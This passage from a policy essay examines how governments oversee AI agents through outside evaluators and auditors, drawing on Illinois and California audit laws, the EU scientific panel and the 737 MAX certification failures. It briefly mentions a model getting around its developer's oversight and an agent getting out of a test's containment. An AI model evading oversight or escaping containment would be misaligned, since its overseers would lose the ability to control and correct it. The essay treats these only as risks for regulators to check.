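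A week before the signing, OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to use. These include time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, which protects users when attackers could exploit a flaw. But a company could also use it to delay an embarrassing finding that puts nobody at risk. A public body could set a fixed limit, such as 90 days, after which findings can be published even if the repair is incomplete.

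### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

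The developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks, so an audit could find full compliance with a weak plan if its commitments are vague enough. The law limits this problem by listing what the framework must cover, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. An auditor who took that item seriously would need the skills to test the company's monitors.

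National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full reports, while the public gets redacted summaries. Hunton's wording could mean that the state also gets only a redacted version, which would be much less useful. Either way, the agency needs someone who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

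People disagree about whether anyone can do these audits. Bramwell's main objection in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) is that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The industry group TechNet told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, was comfortable with the requirement because small specialist firms were emerging and the large accounting firms could do the work. All of them may be partly right. Firms such as Apollo test agents and accounting firms audit controls, but an audit of this kind needs both skills.

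California has set rules for AI auditors but has not required companies to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws after 1 January 2029 must be registered. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help investigators if an agent later caused harm.

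SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Developers have a reason to use one because a court may treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from a model. An executive order brought the preparations forward. The state must publish its approval criteria by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the deadline for the register. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing approved auditors inside AI developers.

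Neither of California's new AI laws requires developers to commission an audit, so a developer with something to hide can decline to have one. Yet one of the sponsors said that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### Experts whom the state chooses

The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to serve two years on a Scientific Panel. The Brussels Times lists their fields as frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, systemic risks and methods of evaluation. Christoph explains that the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate the model. A developer that refuses access for the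 evaluation can be fined 1 percent of its turnover or €7.5 million.

The panel's sixty experts outnumber the 40 or so people in the office's safety unit, but they are appointed to advise rather than work there full time, and only some will be able to test an agent. Christoph considers the pool of outsiders qualified to evaluate frontier models even smaller than the office's own staff. An engineer on the panel may also be unavailable when an incident happens.

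Contracting out evaluations can also leave the government without the results. In 2025 the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose the company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. The two would develop tests together, and developers who had their models tested by Scale could choose whether to share the results with the government. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company argued that governments would otherwise have to build testing facilities that were costly, slow and unlikely to meet demand. Scale had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Such facilities are expensive, but a regulator that helps write a test should insist on seeing the results.

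### What an evaluator has to prove

A company that invites or embeds an evaluator judges whether that evaluator is competent. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI vet individual staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, none of which relates to skill. In practice, an evaluator's published work is the evidence of its skill. METR's published work is good evidence, but a new firm would have little to show.

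The legal requirements are also loose. To register in California under AB 1405, an auditor has to list its certifications and supply an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. It could do both even if no one on its staff had read an agent's transcript. SB 813 is stricter, because applicants must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures and methods to do so, but agents are only one part of that subject. In Illinois, late amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, but Didech's confidence in the large accounting firms suggests that legislators were thinking of a broad group. The EU chose its panel by field, and The Brussels Times does not list agents among those fields.

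California could set a better requirement when it writes its criteria. It could give each applicant 50 transcripts, ten of which contain planted faults such as a refund that nobody approved or a forged command, and ask for a report. Applicants who miss most of the faults should not audit agents. The state would need someone able to write new transcripts each year, because applicants would soon share the old ones.

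### The case for outsiders

Outside organisations can move faster than governments. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the US centre's annual budget. It doesn't need a legislature's permission to add staff or raise salaries. It also had investigators at OpenAI about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, before the EU's power to demand access took effect.

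A single evaluator can also serve several governments. If Illinois, California and the EU each built a team to examine the same five or six developers, they would compete for the same people to do similar work. SB 813 tries to reduce such duplication by letting a developer reuse an audit it commissioned for another purpose, after a check for gaps.

But using outside evaluators does not add to the supply of experts. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need 36 specialists in total, about a third as many as UK AISI's technical staff. Those specialists would come largely from the same pool that UK AISI and the EU AI Office recruit from. Paying outsiders moves the experts to a different employer, and the government has to compete for their time.

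### What depends on the company's consent

A company that grants access can also narrow or withdraw it. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after its own security incidents in 2026, then resumed them with new requirements for the testers. Stopping was prudent, but it left the company to decide when outsiders could examine its models' most dangerous capabilities.

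Auditors have a different weakness, their need for repeat business. The Illinois law probably covers only a handful of developers. If there are five, an auditor that loses one client loses a fifth of the market, and the other four developers will know why. An accounting firm with thousands of clients risks less by offending one. The state could weaken this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers, or by requiring developers to keep the same auditor for a fixed term of several years.

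The developers' secrets also become harder to protect as more outsiders hold them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator with access to an unreleased model is an attractive target, so a public body that relies on an evaluator should inspect its security.

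### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Aviation regulators have been delegating safety work for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets some employees of manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the aircraft's certification in 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposals independently. Boeing had made the software more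 powerful during development, but information about the change was scattered across documents, some of them out of date. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who held delegated authority.

A 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives described how a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees with delegated authority knew about this, but the FAA did not hear of it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the responding employees with such authority said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

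These findings suggest three risks in overseeing agents. An auditor in Illinois who checks a developer's framework could miss a change that isn't in it, just as the FAA missed one when Boeing's documents did not reflect changes to its software. Assessors allowed to speak only to approved staff could miss a finding like the simulator result. And a public body gains little from hiring good specialists if its managers give in when a company complains.

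The comparison fails in several respects. Boeing's delegates were Boeing employees, whereas METR's staff work for METR and can publish. The FAA relied on delegates to approve parts of the design, while embedded evaluators approve nothing. The FAA could also ground the aircraft and had detailed standards and decades of accident records. AI oversight bodies mostly lack these advantages, so they are in a weaker position than the FAA was. Agents also change much faster after release than an aircraft's design does after certification.

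The FAA lacked the people and the information to notice that a piece of delegated work needed its attention, but the two crashes do not prove that delegation cannot work. US airlines had an excellent safety record under the same general system in the years before the crashes. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform and gave the FAA a bigger part in choosing the delegates.

### The smallest team that can judge the work

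Nuclear regulators use the term "intelligent customer" for an organisation with enough in-house expertise to specify, judge and challenge the technical work it buys. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects companies that run nuclear sites to keep this ability when they use contractors. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a similar principle to regulators, which may take outside advice but remain responsible for their decisions and need enough competence to make them.

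An authority that contracts out a test of the airline's booking agent would have to do the following work itself.

| Task of an intelligent customer | What it involves here | Staff it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | State the claim, and choose the tools, scaffold and budget for the test | Evaluation engineer |
| Select | See which bidders find planted faults in a set of transcripts | Evaluation engineer and security researcher |
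| Obtain access | Demand the scenarios, full transcripts and automatic replies | Lawyer and evaluation engineer |
| Supervise | Check the test's containment, and stop it if the agent gets out | Security researcher and programme manager |
| Review | Repeat some runs and read a random sample of transcripts | Evaluation engineer, with a statistician's advice |
| Decide | Order a correction or let the agent stay in use | Head of the authority |

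The review can check a random sample of transcripts rather than repeat all the contractor's work. If the contractor has wrongly passed one transcript in 20, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance, by the rule of three, of including at least one of those errors. A reader who can recognise the fault could check 60 short transcripts from a booking agent within a week or two.

These tasks allow a rough estimate of the smallest workable team. Suppose an authority commissions ten evaluations a year, and each takes five weeks of a specialist's time to specify, supervise and review. Suppose it also runs two evaluations itself, at 15 weeks each, because people who only review contracts gradually lose the ability to do the work. Finally, suppose it investigates two incidents, at 20 weeks each. The total is 50 + 30 + 40 = 120 weeks, or the work of three trained specialists who each have 40 working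 weeks a year. (All these figures are invented, and an authority should replace them with its own.)

Three posts would not be enough, because people leave. With two-year stays and slow hiring, as in the earlier example of a body with 20 posts, a trained person fills each post only 60 percent of the time, so the authority would need five specialist posts. If people stayed six years, it would need four. Either way, it also needs a lawyer and a programme manager, and it can borrow a statistician. At the top of UK AISI's pay scale, five specialists would cost £725,000 a year in salaries, about 4 percent of the budget of Britain's equality commission.

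Five specialists would be a sensible minimum for an authority that oversees how businesses use agents. The EU AI Office needs many more because it has to challenge developers' claims about new models. The only outsiders who know those models well may be working at the developer's invitation.
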